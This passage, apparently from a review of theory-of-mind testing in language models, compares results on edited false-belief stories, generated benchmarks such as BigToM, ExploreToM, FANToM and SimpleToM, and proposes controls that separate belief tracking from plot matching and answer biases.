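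The other control addresses the possibility that the longer sentence might weaken the label's influence by putting more words between the label and the answer. Pi and colleagues kept the length the same but had Anna recognise "what it says", and GPT-4 was right only 27.14% of the time. But this wording mentions the label again just before the answer, so it doesn't keep the distance the same. It also lowered the score by 13 points compared with the version in which she only looks. The control mainly shows that GPT-4 favours the label when the sentence ends with the label and the contents when it ends with the contents, which a model could do without considering Anna's beliefs.

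In a stricter control, Anna would read the label with her eyes on the lid while her brother looks at the container and recognises what is inside. The story would keep the same phrase and verb, but Anna would not learn what is inside. If GPT-4 still switched to "ice cream", it would be responding to the words and not to whose belief they describe.

The experiment counts against the simplest version of plot matching, because a model that always completed the plot would have answered "jam" in every row. Pi and colleagues point out that their additions don't make the stories more like Kosinski's originals, so a closer resemblance to familiar text is an unlikely reason for the gains. I would put more weight on a graded version, in which the plot is a strong preference that other evidence can overcome. GPT-4 answered correctly about 20% of the time in the original, 40% when Anna looked, and nearly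 90% when she recognised the contents. Those numbers fit a preference for the label that weakens as the text becomes more explicit. They also fit a missing inference without any plot matching, and we can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

### When the form of the question is the obstacle

A different kind of story gives a clearer example of a task demand hiding an ability. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave people and models a test about tactless remarks. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible. The question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The expected answer is no, and GPT-4 did much worse than people on the test.

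Of 349 responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, only two claimed that the speaker did know. In almost all their errors, the models said that the story didn't contain enough information to be sure, which is strictly true. When the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every story right. The original wording required it to reach a conclusion and commit to it, and it had failed to commit.

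A gain like this can also be misleading, because "didn't know" was the right answer to every story. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote versions in which the remark implied that the speaker did know, and neutral versions that implied neither. GPT-4's answers changed with the story, much as people's did. Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, had beaten people on the original test, but its answers did not differ between the neutral stories and those that implied knowledge. Its high score probably came from a tendency to answer "didn't know".

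SCALPEL has no counterpart to that second step. The contents are the right answer in all eight versions, so any sentence that pushes a model towards answering with the contents will raise its score, whatever the reason. The researchers could add "she looks at the container" to the ordinary stories with an opaque container, where Anna should still believe the label. If GPT-4 moved towards the contents there too, the rise from 20% to 40% would have little to do with what Anna can see.

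The demand argument also doesn't easily explain why GPT-4 scored below chance, since a model that had only failed to track the story would score near chance. An overloaded model might default to the usual plot, but then plot matching is still part of the explanation.

### People fail half of the edits too

Ullman assumed that his edits would not matter to anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues tested that assumption after a reviewer of their paper asked for harder false-belief stories and offered one about concert tickets. Anna puts the tickets in the side pocket of her purse and leaves the purse with Beth. While Anna is away, Beth only thinks about taking the tickets out. She moves them to the front pocket after Anna comes back. GPT-4 answered that Anna would check the side pocket. The reviewer guessed that developmental psychologists who had seen countless Sally-Anne stories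 might also get it wrong if they were skimming.

Strachan and colleagues applied Ullman's four transfer edits to three stories, which gave fifteen new items. They collected fifteen answers to each item from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The models did poorly, as in earlier studies. The researchers also tested 757 people, about fifty per item, and each person answered one item. People also failed half of the edits.

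In their reply to the reviewer, in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, the researchers report that people did poorly on stories where the character's belief can change only after he comes back into the room. Of Ullman's edits, this fits the transparent containers and the change from "in" to "on", since John has to return before he can see the cat. In the other two, the phone call and the question about Mark, the character already has the relevant belief before John returns.

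These are apparently also the two edits on which GPT-4 scored zero in the test by Shapira and colleagues. Adults have a theory of mind and still fail these edits, which weakens any argument that a model lacks one simply because it fails them too. People may not have been wrong as uniformly as GPT-4, or for the same reasons. Someone answering a single question in an online survey may also recognise the old plot and stop reading carefully.

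Strachan and colleagues can't separate those reasons either. A person or a model might stick to the familiar script, or might follow the events but not think about the glass. I suspect the wording adds to the difficulty. "John will look for the cat in the" could refer to where he goes first, and if he expects the cat in the basket, he may well walk over to it before he looks around the room. The story doesn't rule this out, so the old location is a defensible answer.

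Pi and colleagues cite this human result as if it concerned the misleading-label stories, but the edited items were all unexpected transfers. Their own study has no human participants, so it is unknown how people would do on the story about Anna's ice cream. People would presumably find it easier than the story in which John returns, since Anna is already facing the container when she reads the label.

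People and models all did almost perfectly on the unedited stories in the same study, including newly written ones, but these stories could not have shown whether a model was matching a fixed plot. In the true-belief control, the second character moves a *different* object, so the first character's object stays where it was and the right answer is the original place, as in the false-belief version. A model that always named the last location mentioned would fail, but one that always named the first hiding place would get full marks.

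### Reasoning models and the flower in the bag

The models in these studies all date from 2023. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* applies Ullman's edits to newer ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, xAI's Grok-3-mini and Anthropic's Claude. The researchers tested Claude with its reasoning on and off. They also wrote new stories in case the models had seen Ullman's in training. In one, Jake finds a Nike-labelled shoebox full of toys. In another, Adu puts a flower in a bag and Lin moves it to an aquarium.

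Each story has two questions. An answer earned full credit if both the conclusion and the reasoning were right, and half credit if the reasoning was nearly right or the model corrected itself when asked to explain. The table shows the percentage of available credit earned.

| Edit | Claude | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 | Grok-3-mini | Claude, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shoebox is see-through | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
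| Jake cannot read the road sign | 100 | 75 | 50 | 100 | 75 |
| A friend has told Jake what is in the box | 100 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Jake filled and labelled the box himself | 100 | 100 | 75 | 75 | 50 |
| The flower is in a transparent bag | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| The flower is on the furniture, not in it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lin phones Adu about the move | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |

The reasoning models did well on most of what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had gotten wrong. All but one got full credit for the see-through shoebox story, which is similar to the SCALPEL stories that GPT-4 got right a fifth of the time. The shoebox story says outright that you can see what is inside, but that kind of hint had not helped GPT-4, so the newer models appear to make better use of it.

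Each edit has only one story, so a single odd question can change a result considerably. GPT-5 scored 50 on the road sign story because it got a zero on which way Jake will turn his car. Jake can't read the sign, so there is no good answer, and nothing in the question indicates that the model can say so. DeepSeek-R1 had a similar problem in the story with the friend. It reasoned that Jake knew about the toys and had no cause to be delighted, then that the text said he *was* delighted, and eventually answered "true". It had accepted as fact a sentence whose truth it was supposed to judge, which looks more like confusion about the question than about Jake's beliefs.

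The two edits on which all the models did worst correspond to the two that people seem to have failed. In both, Adu can learn where the flower is only by seeing it when he returns. The paper argues that these edits are not trivial, because a reader has to picture the room to realise that the flower is in plain view. People do this so easily that they overlook the step, whereas a model has to work out from the words that the flower is visible.

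I find this only partly convincing. The same models coped with see-through cardboard, so they can use visibility when the text makes it prominent. The flower stories also keep the misleading cue from Ullman's cat stories, the sentence that says Adu "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away". That cue can't be the whole cause, because the reasoning models got the phone-call story entirely right and it includes the same sentence. But the phone-call story states what Adu learned, while in the two stories the models failed, he has to learn it by looking, and the text never mentions that he looks.

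Claude's summary of its reasoning about the flower on the suitcase contains several of the proposed causes. Claude lists the events correctly, including that Lin moved the flower. It then calls Adu's ignorance the key point, describes the story as a "classic false belief task", and concludes that he will look where he left the flower. It doesn't consider what he would see on entering. The paper acknowledges that this could be a learned association with the famous test, but still prefers the explanation that the model doesn't picture what Adu would see. Classifying the story as a familiar type may itself keep a model from picturing the scene. The paper also notes that a summary is weak evidence about causes, because the steps a model writes down are not always the ones that produced its answer.

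Researchers could help separate these causes by testing four versions of the flower story, with and without the sentence about what Adu doesn't know, and with and without a sentence in which he looks around the room. If removing the first sentence were enough for models to answer correctly, its wording had been misleading them. If they answered correctly only when the second was added, they had been failing to infer what Adu would see. If they still chose the old place with the first sentence removed and the second added, plot matching would be the best explanation.

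### Finding the answer more reliably

The paper attributes the progress to greater reliability, not to a new kind of reasoning about minds. It draws on Yang Yue and colleagues (2025), who argue that reasoning training helps a model reach solutions more reliably when it could already find them sometimes, but doesn't enable it to find new ones.

Claude's results with reasoning on and off fit this view. It earned 71% of the credit with reasoning on and 50% with reasoning off. The difference consists entirely of half credits. With reasoning off, Claude scored zero only on the two edits it failed in both settings.

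In one story, Jake filled and labelled the box himself, and Claude first answered that he would believe the label over his memory of packing it. When asked "Why?", Claude changed its answer and explained that he had put the toys there moments before. It could evidently produce the right reasoning, but hadn't done so the first time. The question may have helped, since "Why?" can suggest that an answer was wrong, and Claude's reply began by agreeing that the user was right to question it.

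Fourteen questions are too few to establish the general claim. Claude with its reasoning switched off has still had reasoning training, so the comparison shows the effect of writing out steps, not the effect of the training. The paper proposes a better test, in which the model from before that training tries each question many times. If it answered the question about the flower in the bag correctly once in fifty attempts, it would have the ability but use it unreliably. If it never answered correctly, more attempts would not help.

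### More reasoning, and a stronger lean towards the old location

These gains may be consistent with Kouwenhoven and colleagues' finding that reasoning models had a larger crossover between "thinks" and "goes to get", because that study scored the next word, before the model could write anything down. A model may lean towards the start location after "thinks" and then notice, as it works through the story, that David watched the move. Claude's reversal about the shoebox follows this pattern. That study also used smaller open-weight models. Scoring one model on the same 192 texts by both methods would show how much of the preference remains after the model writes out its reasoning.

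Some of it may well survive. The reasoning paper reprints results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for a reworded version of ToMi, the set of computer-generated transfer stories. For some models, they varied the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions |
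|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 38.5 | 80.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 |
| o1, medium effort | 96.0 | 45.5 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 |

With more reasoning effort, OpenAI's o3-mini became almost perfect on false-belief questions and much worse on true-belief ones, while its average stayed at about 64%. If its wrong answers name the other location, it chose the old location 28 or 29 percentage points more often when the character was mistaken than when the character knew the facts, at every level of effort. The extra reasoning made it attribute false beliefs more often but did not make it better at telling which characters held them.

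By contrast, more reasoning effort raised the true-belief score of OpenAI's o1 by 12 points and barely lowered its false-belief score, so more reasoning doesn't always push a model towards the familiar plot. Even at its best, o1 got about half of the true-belief questions wrong.

The developers have since released stronger models than any of these, GPT-5 included, so the failures in this section shouldn't be taken as limits of current systems. If a newer model scores high on the edited stories, that score should still be read alongside its false-belief score, because a model can pass most of the edits just by reporting the facts.

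## Stories generated to balance the cues

A person has to write each edited story, check that it makes sense and keep everything but the edit the same, so the results on edited stories come from few examples. A generator is a procedure that assembles stories from parts. Its designer decides once which parts can vary, and the generator then produces matched versions of every story, with their correct answers.

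### A template with a switch for what the character sees

Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, used this method to make a test called BigToM. They began with a causal template, a list of story parts that shows which part influences which. A character has a goal, perceives something and forms a belief. An event then changes the world, and the character either perceives it or doesn't before acting. GPT-4 filled the template 200 times, writing a sentence for each part, and the researchers combined each set of sentences in 25 ways to make 5,000 test items.

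In one story, Mei, a pearl diver, wants a pearl for her grandmother's birthday. She spots an oyster of the right size and age and believes it contains one. An octopus opens the oyster, which turns out to be empty, and swims away. The next sentence has two versions, one in which "Mei notices the octopus opening the oyster" and one in which she does not.

| Question | Mei notices | Mei does not notice |
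|---|---|---|
| Belief: does she think there is a pearl in the oyster? | No, it is empty | Yes |
| Action: what will she do? | Search for another oyster | Dive down to collect this one |
| From action back to belief | She searches for another oyster, so she thinks this one is empty | She dives down to collect it, so she thinks it has a pearl |

The action question takes one more step than the belief question, because the reader has to combine Mei's belief with her goal. The story in the last row describes what Mei does but not whether she noticed the octopus, so the reader has to infer her belief from her action.

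The researchers could also leave out the sentence that states Mei's initial belief and replace the octopus with a harmless event. In the harmless version, a school of bright fish swims past, and Mei should still expect a pearl whether or not she sees the fish. This version catches a model that answers "empty" whenever Mei notices something, a rule much like the one based on "watches" in the wine story. GPT-4 got about 99% of the belief questions in these controls right.

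A slightly longer rule would still pass by naming the last state mentioned if Mei notices the event and the first if she doesn't. This rule also works in the version with the fish, because that story mentions only the pearl. It fails on questions that ask what Mei believes given what she does, because those stories don't say whether she noticed the event.

### Opposite mistakes about beliefs and actions

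The table gives the results for stories that state the initial belief, with no worked example in the prompt. Each cell gives the percentage correct on true-belief stories, on false-belief stories, and on both versions of the same story. Guessing would get both right 25% of the time.

| Model | Belief | Action | From action back to belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91 / 99 / 90 | 98 / 92 / 90 | 62 / 77 / 40 |
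| Claude 2 | 55 / 94 / 52 | 96 / 49 / 47 | 30 / 82 / 24 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35 / 95 / 31 | 97 / 22 / 20 | 10 / 92 / 7 |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 27 / 98 / 25 | 96 / 31 / 29 | 12 / 96 / 9 |

On false-belief stories, davinci-003 answered belief questions as well as GPT-4, but it usually gave the same answer when the character had seen the change. This was largely because the stories included a sentence stating the character's initial belief. A model that copies "Mei believes that the oyster she spotted contains a pearl" is right only if Mei doesn't notice the octopus. When Gandhi and colleagues removed the initial belief from the stories, davinci-003 scored 82% on both versions.

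When asked about actions, the weaker models made the opposite mistake, usually predicting that a character with a false belief would act on facts she didn't know. Whether their answers tended to match the old or the new state of affairs depended on the question.

People also find it hard to infer a belief from an action. The 20 participants got 82% of these questions right in true-belief stories and 72% in false-belief ones, probably because an action doesn't always show whether somebody has learned of a change. GPT-4's errors also depended on the sentence stating the belief. Without it, GPT-4's true-belief score rose from 62% to 86% and its false-belief score fell from 77% to 53%, but it still got both versions right in 40% of stories.

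*Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tested three small models on these questions. On questions that require inferring a belief from an action, the models scored between 57.5% and 86% on true-belief stories but only 40% to 46.5% on false-belief ones. It reports that small models are already near the ceiling on BigToM's other inferences. BigToM's direct questions have therefore become too easy to tell many models apart, even small ones.

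GPT-4 might have had an advantage on stories it had written, so Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 2 write another 750 items. GPT-4 scored 86% on both sets. Claude 2 scored 68% on its own items and 71% on GPT-4's, so writing the stories gave neither model an obvious advantage. About 3% of the original stories contained common-sense errors.

BigToM's stories also state what the character perceived, so a model doesn't have to make the inference that caused trouble with transparent containers. Gandhi and colleagues treat that inference as a separate skill. They report that GPT-4 succeeded on the transparent-container stories once they added that the character "can see through" the object. Pi and colleagues had found no benefit from adding that anyone could see inside, so it may matter whether the sentence names the character.

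### Computing what each character believes

BigToM stories contain one change and one person who may miss it. ExploreToM, the generator that Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, introduced, builds longer stories from formal actions. A program keeps a record of the facts, what each character believes about them, and what each character thinks the others believe. If Beth leaves the kitchen, the program updates the record as follows:

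1. It checks that Beth is in the kitchen, since she can't leave otherwise.
2. It changes her location and leaves all other facts as they were.
3. Everyone in the kitchen now believes that she has left.
4. Everyone elsewhere still believes that she is there.
5. Those in the kitchen believe that the others present know she has left, and that people elsewhere do not.

Characters can also move objects between containers or rooms, change them (by salting an apple, for example), and tell each other things in private or in public. Two modifiers make simple word rules fail by separating being in the room from seeing what happens there. An absent character can watch in secret, perhaps through a security camera, and a character who is present can be distracted by a phone.

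The answers come from the program's record, without a language model. In a check of 100 questions, human answers matched the program's 99% of the time.

Randomly generated stories would make a poor test. When Sclar and colleagues sampled stories with two people and two moves, only 13% contained a question whose answer depended on which character it was about. With four people and four moves, 32% did. In every setting they sampled, 5% to 9% of questions had an answer that differed from the facts, so a model that always reported the facts would score above 90%.

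### Searching for stories that a model gets wrong

To find harder stories, Sclar and colleagues used A* search, a standard method for finding a low-cost path through many possibilities. The program extends a story by three actions at a time and gives each partial story *s* a score:

f(*s*) = g(*s*) + h(*s*)

Here g is the proportion of questions about the story that a chosen model answers correctly. The second term, h, is 0.1 times the proportion of 50 random continuations that fail to meet the user's requirements, such as the number of characters. The program extends stories with lower scores first. If the model answers 40% of the questions about a story correctly and half of the continuations fail, the story scores 0.45 and would be extended before a story with 70% correct answers.

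A language model can then turn the list of actions into prose, one step at a time, while a model acting as judge checks that the characters' beliefs haven't changed. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy was 12 percentage points higher on the prose versions, at 61%, partly because the prose sometimes spelled out what characters knew. Human agreement with the answers fell to 89%. Sclar and colleagues therefore tested models on the lists of actions and used prose only for training.

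In one of the stories, Sarah puts a prototype in a metal filing cabinet while David is in the room. David leaves, and Mark comes in and moves the prototype to a wooden chest. Sarah stays in the room the whole time. GPT-4o correctly answered that David would look in the cabinet and Mark in the chest, but it said Sarah would look in the cabinet too. That mistake fits the usual plot, in which Sarah would have missed the move.

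### What the 9% measures

The study is best known for accuracies "as low as" 0% for Llama 3.1 70B and 9% for GPT-4o, which are each model's worst results across 18 combinations of actions. GPT-4o's 9% came from stories in which characters moved objects between containers and rooms. It scored 77% when the stories centred on private conversations.

The 9% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown, which separates questions whose answer depends on the character from questions that every character would answer the same way. In the setting with the 9% figure, GPT-4o got 58% of the character-dependent questions right and 9% of the others. Its accuracy over all the questions would then be about 21%, so the headline 9% must have some other basis.

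Sclar and colleagues conclude that models are bad at tracking the state of the world. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) gives some support to this conclusion. Scores on theory-of-mind tests rose substantially when a separate program did the parsing and state tracking, which suggests that the tests may mainly measure those skills.

But a preference for the usual false-belief plot could produce the same low scores. If every character sees an object move, a question about any character's belief works like a true-belief control, and a model that applies the false-belief plot will get it wrong. An accuracy of 9%, like GPT-4's scores of zero on some edited stories, looks more like a consistent bias than a model losing track. The search also favours stories in which a model's biases lead to wrong answers.

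A broader objection to this selection is that stories chosen because a model fails them understate its general ability. Sclar and colleagues respond by giving the same stories to other models. On a sample that included questions about what one character thinks another believes, GPT-4o scored 61% on stories selected against itself, 68% on those selected against Llama and 74% on those selected against Mixtral, another open-weight model. Some of the difficulty was therefore specific to GPT-4o, but much of it remained when the stories were selected against other models.

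The reply only partly succeeds, because the stories that Llama or Mixtral failed on had also been selected for difficulty, and models may share biases. Stories chosen at random, with equal numbers of questions about informed and mistaken characters, would give a fairer estimate of how often GPT-4o misjudges beliefs. The 9% accuracy shows only that the search could find settings in which GPT-4o did very badly.

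### Training on the generated stories

Sclar and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 80,000 generated questions with their answers. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, which asks about beliefs nested several levels deep. On BigToM, it rose only from 75% to 81%. On FANToM, it stayed below 1%, which the researchers attribute to the length of that test's conversations. ToMi and Hi-ToM, which had the largest gains, are also the tests most like the training data, because their stories are built from much the same actions.

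Training on generated stories could therefore teach a model the generator's regularities instead of belief tracking. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen 2.5 models on 3,200 questions from ExploreToM and a Hi-ToM generator. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, improved from 61% to 93% on ExploreToM's bare stories, where GPT-4o scored 67%. On the prose versions it gained only 18 points, to 73%, so part of what it had learned depended on the format.

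Lu and colleagues trained the models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers in the right format. As the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 41% to 79%, its responses became 88% shorter. Training directly on the answers worked about as well as reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model may be able to solve these tests without simulating each character's mental state step by step. Short responses don't prove this, because a model may track beliefs without writing them down. The 7-billion-parameter models kept writing out their steps. One model's steps helped GPT-4o-mini answer deeply nested questions, even after the researchers removed the conclusions from those steps.

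Lu and colleagues left ExploreToM's yes-or-no questions out of their training data because the answers were "highly biased". So a generator can compute every answer correctly and still produce too many of one kind. A skew like this might explain why the smallest model scored 61% on ExploreToM before any training, but only 29% on ToMi.

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, found more direct signs of a learned pattern. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Hi-ToM questions with up to three levels of nesting. It scored 73%, 78% and 87% on those levels, and 94% on the fourth, which it wasn't trained on. Before training, its scores fell from 66% on the first level to 34% on the fourth. Belief tracking should get harder with each level, so the rising scores suggest that the model had learned a rule that happened to work on the deeper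 questions.

What the models had learned also did not carry over to other tests. On OpenToM, a set of longer narratives, every trained version scored between 57% and 62%, compared with 59% for the untrained model when it wrote out its steps. Training on ExploreToM alone lowered the score on FANToM from 27% to 14.5%.

Sclar and colleagues argue that their generator reduces the risk of leaked test data because it can always search for new stories against the latest model. This protects well against memorised items, but new stories from the same generator still follow its rules, such as the rule that everyone in a room sees what happens there by default. Sclar and colleagues left secret watchers and distracted characters out of the training data for their Llama model. Testing a model trained on such data on those cases should show whether it has learned to track who saw what or only who was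 in the room.

### Results for newer models

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, generated much shorter stories. Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. The model completes "Carol thinks the cup is". The order of the two painters varies independently of which one Carol sees, so a model can't succeed by always naming the last colour. One 3-billion-parameter model scored 87%, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on whether the painter Carol saw went last. Three 7-billion-parameter models did well in either order, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors. Nobody leaves and nothing is hidden in these stories, so familiarity with the usual plot is unlikely to explain the success. A model could still succeed by finding the name after "sees" and copying that person's colour.

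GPT-5 did equally well in a false-belief test described in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which ran 1,350 trials across five model settings. The researchers varied the names, colours and objects. At three levels of reasoning effort, GPT-5 assigned a probability of about 100% to the container that matched the character's belief. GPT-4o's answers varied more, averaging 43% in one condition and about 77% in others. But the same container was correct in every condition, so a model that always named the start location would also have scored perfectly.

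For *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 expand 46 kinds of task into 8,513 items, which people then checked. They asked each question five times with the options in different orders. Of the 22 models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max averaged above 80%. Accuracy on most questions of the older kinds was between 90% and 100%. On tasks about what another person can perceive, median accuracy was about 20%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

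The researchers' procedure may have favoured GPT-5.1, because they revised or discarded items when its answer differed from the human annotators' answer. This check could remove some of the stories that GPT-5.1 gets wrong, so its score may overstate its ability. ExploreToM's search, by contrast, keeps the stories that a model gets wrong.

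## Whether one attributed belief governs all the answers

Suppose Marta has moved the wine, but David still thinks it is in the garage. He will look for it there, and he doesn't know that Marta moved it. He would also send a guest to the garage for a bottle, and if the guest came back empty-handed, it would be unfair to call David a liar. A reader who has worked out David's belief can use it to answer questions about all of this. A cue tied to one wording is much less useful. The hint in "thinks" doesn't help with a question that leaves the verb out, and a habit of naming the first hiding place doesn't help with a question about who knows of the move.

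Researchers can therefore ask several questions about the same story and check whether the answers are consistent with each other. This doesn't require guessing in advance which shortcut a model uses, whereas editing a story does. BigToM's results already contained a hint of such inconsistency, since the weaker models made opposite mistakes about beliefs and actions.

### Conversations that people leave and rejoin

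*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) uses 256 conversations in which people come and go. In one, Kailey leaves to get coffee, and while she is away, Linda tells David and Sally about her new dog, a golden retriever. Kailey then rejoins the conversation. A model asked what breed Kailey would think the dog is should answer that she doesn't know. Like a false-belief task, this question depends on keeping Kailey's information apart from the reader's, but it isn't quite one, because she is uninformed rather than mistaken.

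The researchers ask about each missed fact in six ways:

- What does Kailey believe about the breed? The model answers once in its own words and once by choosing between two options.
- Who could correctly answer the question "What is the breed of Linda's dog?" The model lists the people, and also answers yes or no for each of them.
- Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? The model again gives a list and a set of yes-or-no answers.

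Giving the same answer every time can't pass the whole set, because the correct answer is "no" for Kailey and "yes" for the others. Matching words is also a poor strategy, because the researchers made the wrong belief option share more words with the conversation than the right one does. GPT-3 davinci-003 picked the right option only 17.7% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

The table gives the percentage of sets answered correctly when models saw only the relevant part of the conversation. In the "who" columns, a set counts as correct only if the list and all the yes-or-no answers are right, and "everything" covers all the questions except the open-ended one. The last two columns are calculated from the first three. They show roughly what "everything" would be if success on one kind of question were independent of success on another, and the highest value it could reach.

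| | Belief, two options | Who could answer | Who knows the fact | Everything | If unrelated | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 93.8 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 77 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4 | 73.3 | 28.6 | 29.0 | 12.3 | 6 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, told to think step by step | 80.6 | 40.2 | 57.7 | 26.6 | 19 | 40.2 |
| Flan-T5 XL, trained on similar conversations | 93.4 | 55.9 | 54.4 | 53.7 | 28 | 54.4 |

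GPT-4 chose the right belief most of the time but often couldn't identify who had the information that belief depended on. Kim and colleagues call this "illusory" theory of mind. But the 12.3% is twice what unrelated answers would produce, so GPT-4's answers had some common basis, though a weak one.

The last row complicates the argument from consistency, because consistent answers rule out cues tied to one wording but not a cue that works for all of them. Flan-T5 XL, an older Google model, answered almost no sets entirely correctly until the researchers trained it on part of FANToM. After that, when it correctly identified who knew the fact, it nearly always got the rest of the set right too. It may have learned to track who was present, but it could also have learned that whoever announces "I'm back" lacks the information, a rule that would work equally well in every format.

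GPT-4 had trouble with the lists partly because one wrong name makes the whole answer wrong. A set contains about 3.8 people on average. GPT-4 scored about 90% on the yes-or-no questions about who knew the fact, so if its mistakes about each person were independent, it should have got about 68% of the lists right, but it got 36.4%. When it wrote out its steps, the expected score by the same calculation was 73%, and it got 63.6%. Without those steps, switching from yes-or-no questions to lists therefore lowered its score by much more than the extra chances for error can explain.

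The mistakes also changed with the format. When models listed people, their mistake was mostly to include those who had missed the information, while on yes-or-no questions they more often said that someone who had the information didn't know it. Kim and colleagues also checked how often a model's answers about one person agreed across the "who" questions, whether or not they were right. GPT-4's answers agreed for 66.8% of the people, or 73.4% when it wrote out its steps.

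Questions about the fact itself test comprehension. Davinci-003 did fairly well on these, better than some models that outscored it on belief questions, so its belief errors can't all come from missing what people said. But irrelevant text makes the task harder. GPT-4's score fell from 12.3% to 4.5% when it had to read the whole conversation.

All of these models are from 2023 or earlier. The later FANToM scores in the previous section come from small models and perhaps different scoring methods, so they are weak evidence about stronger systems.

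### Moldy chips at the checkout

In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) ask three questions about a two-sentence story. A can of Pringles contains moldy chips. Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mold, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable.

The answers form a chain. Mary can't see into the can, so she doesn't know about the mold, so she will pay, and she has done nothing unreasonable. The story never says that she "sees" or "notices" anything, which removes a cue that BigToM's stories depend on. Language models drafted 3,600 such stories, involving hidden defects, unseen misconduct, locked phones and so on. The researchers kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all accepted. They later added results for newer models, the latest being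 GPT-5 from August 2025. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 91.8 | 22.1 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
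| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-5 almost always recognized that a character like Mary was unaware of a fact like the mold. Yet in about a third of the stories it predicted that the character would act as if she knew, and more often than not it called her action unreasonable. Scores don't rise steadily with newer models. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, was better at predicting and judging actions than GPT-5 or the full o1, which scored 58.8% on prediction and 32.5% on judgment. Raising o1's reasoning effort added less than two points to either score.

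A model that had merely lost track of what Mary knew would score about 50% on the last question. Llama 3.1 405B scored 10%, so it was consistently judging Mary by whether there was mold, not by whether she knew about it.

GPT-4o's written reasoning about another story shows how this can happen. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbor sees her carrying the box to a community garden. GPT-4o lists the snake and what the neighbor sees, then writes that safety "would likely be" the neighbor's main concern "given that the toolbox contains a dangerous snake". It predicts that the neighbor will call animal control instead of offering to help carry the box, without addressing whether the neighbor knows about the snake.

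Gu and colleagues then gave three models help. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on what the character will do, followed by the percentage on whether that action was reasonable.

| Help | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1, 405 billion | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 / 15.3 | 58.2 / 10.0 | 67.0 / 24.9 |
| A reminder of its own answer about awareness | 82.8 / 42.2 | 89.5 / 25.8 | 96.9 / 84.1 |
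| "Think step by step" | 62.8 / 39.2 | 57.2 / 35.2 | 77.2 / 39.4 |
| Think step by step about who is aware of what | 87.4 / 86.7 | 87.5 / 79.9 | 92.7 / 77.8 |
| The same, plus the reminder | 93.5 / 94.7 | 94.9 / 90.7 | 96.9 / 96.5 |

With the reminder, which only repeated an answer Claude had already given, its accuracy at predicting actions rose from 67% to 97%. So the models could draw the later conclusions, but even after recognizing that Mary didn't know, they often didn't use that fact unless the prompt made its relevance prominent.

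This reading depends on the high awareness scores reflecting a real inference, which the design can't establish. The character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100% on the first question. The smallest Llama in the table, with 1 billion parameters, got 91.8%, while the 3-billion version got 62.1%. The smaller model may have scored higher just because it was more likely to answer "no", and probably not because it was better at working out what people know.

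Tests that give models hints have the same weakness. "She will pay" and "that was reasonable" are always the right answers, so any hint that draws attention to ignorance will raise the scores. A matching set of stories in which Mary opens the can and finds the mold before she reaches the cashier would show whether the hint makes models use her knowledge or just pushes them towards one answer. Gu and colleagues left such stories out on purpose because a model can get them right by reporting the facts, but they are needed here as controls, as in the wine story.

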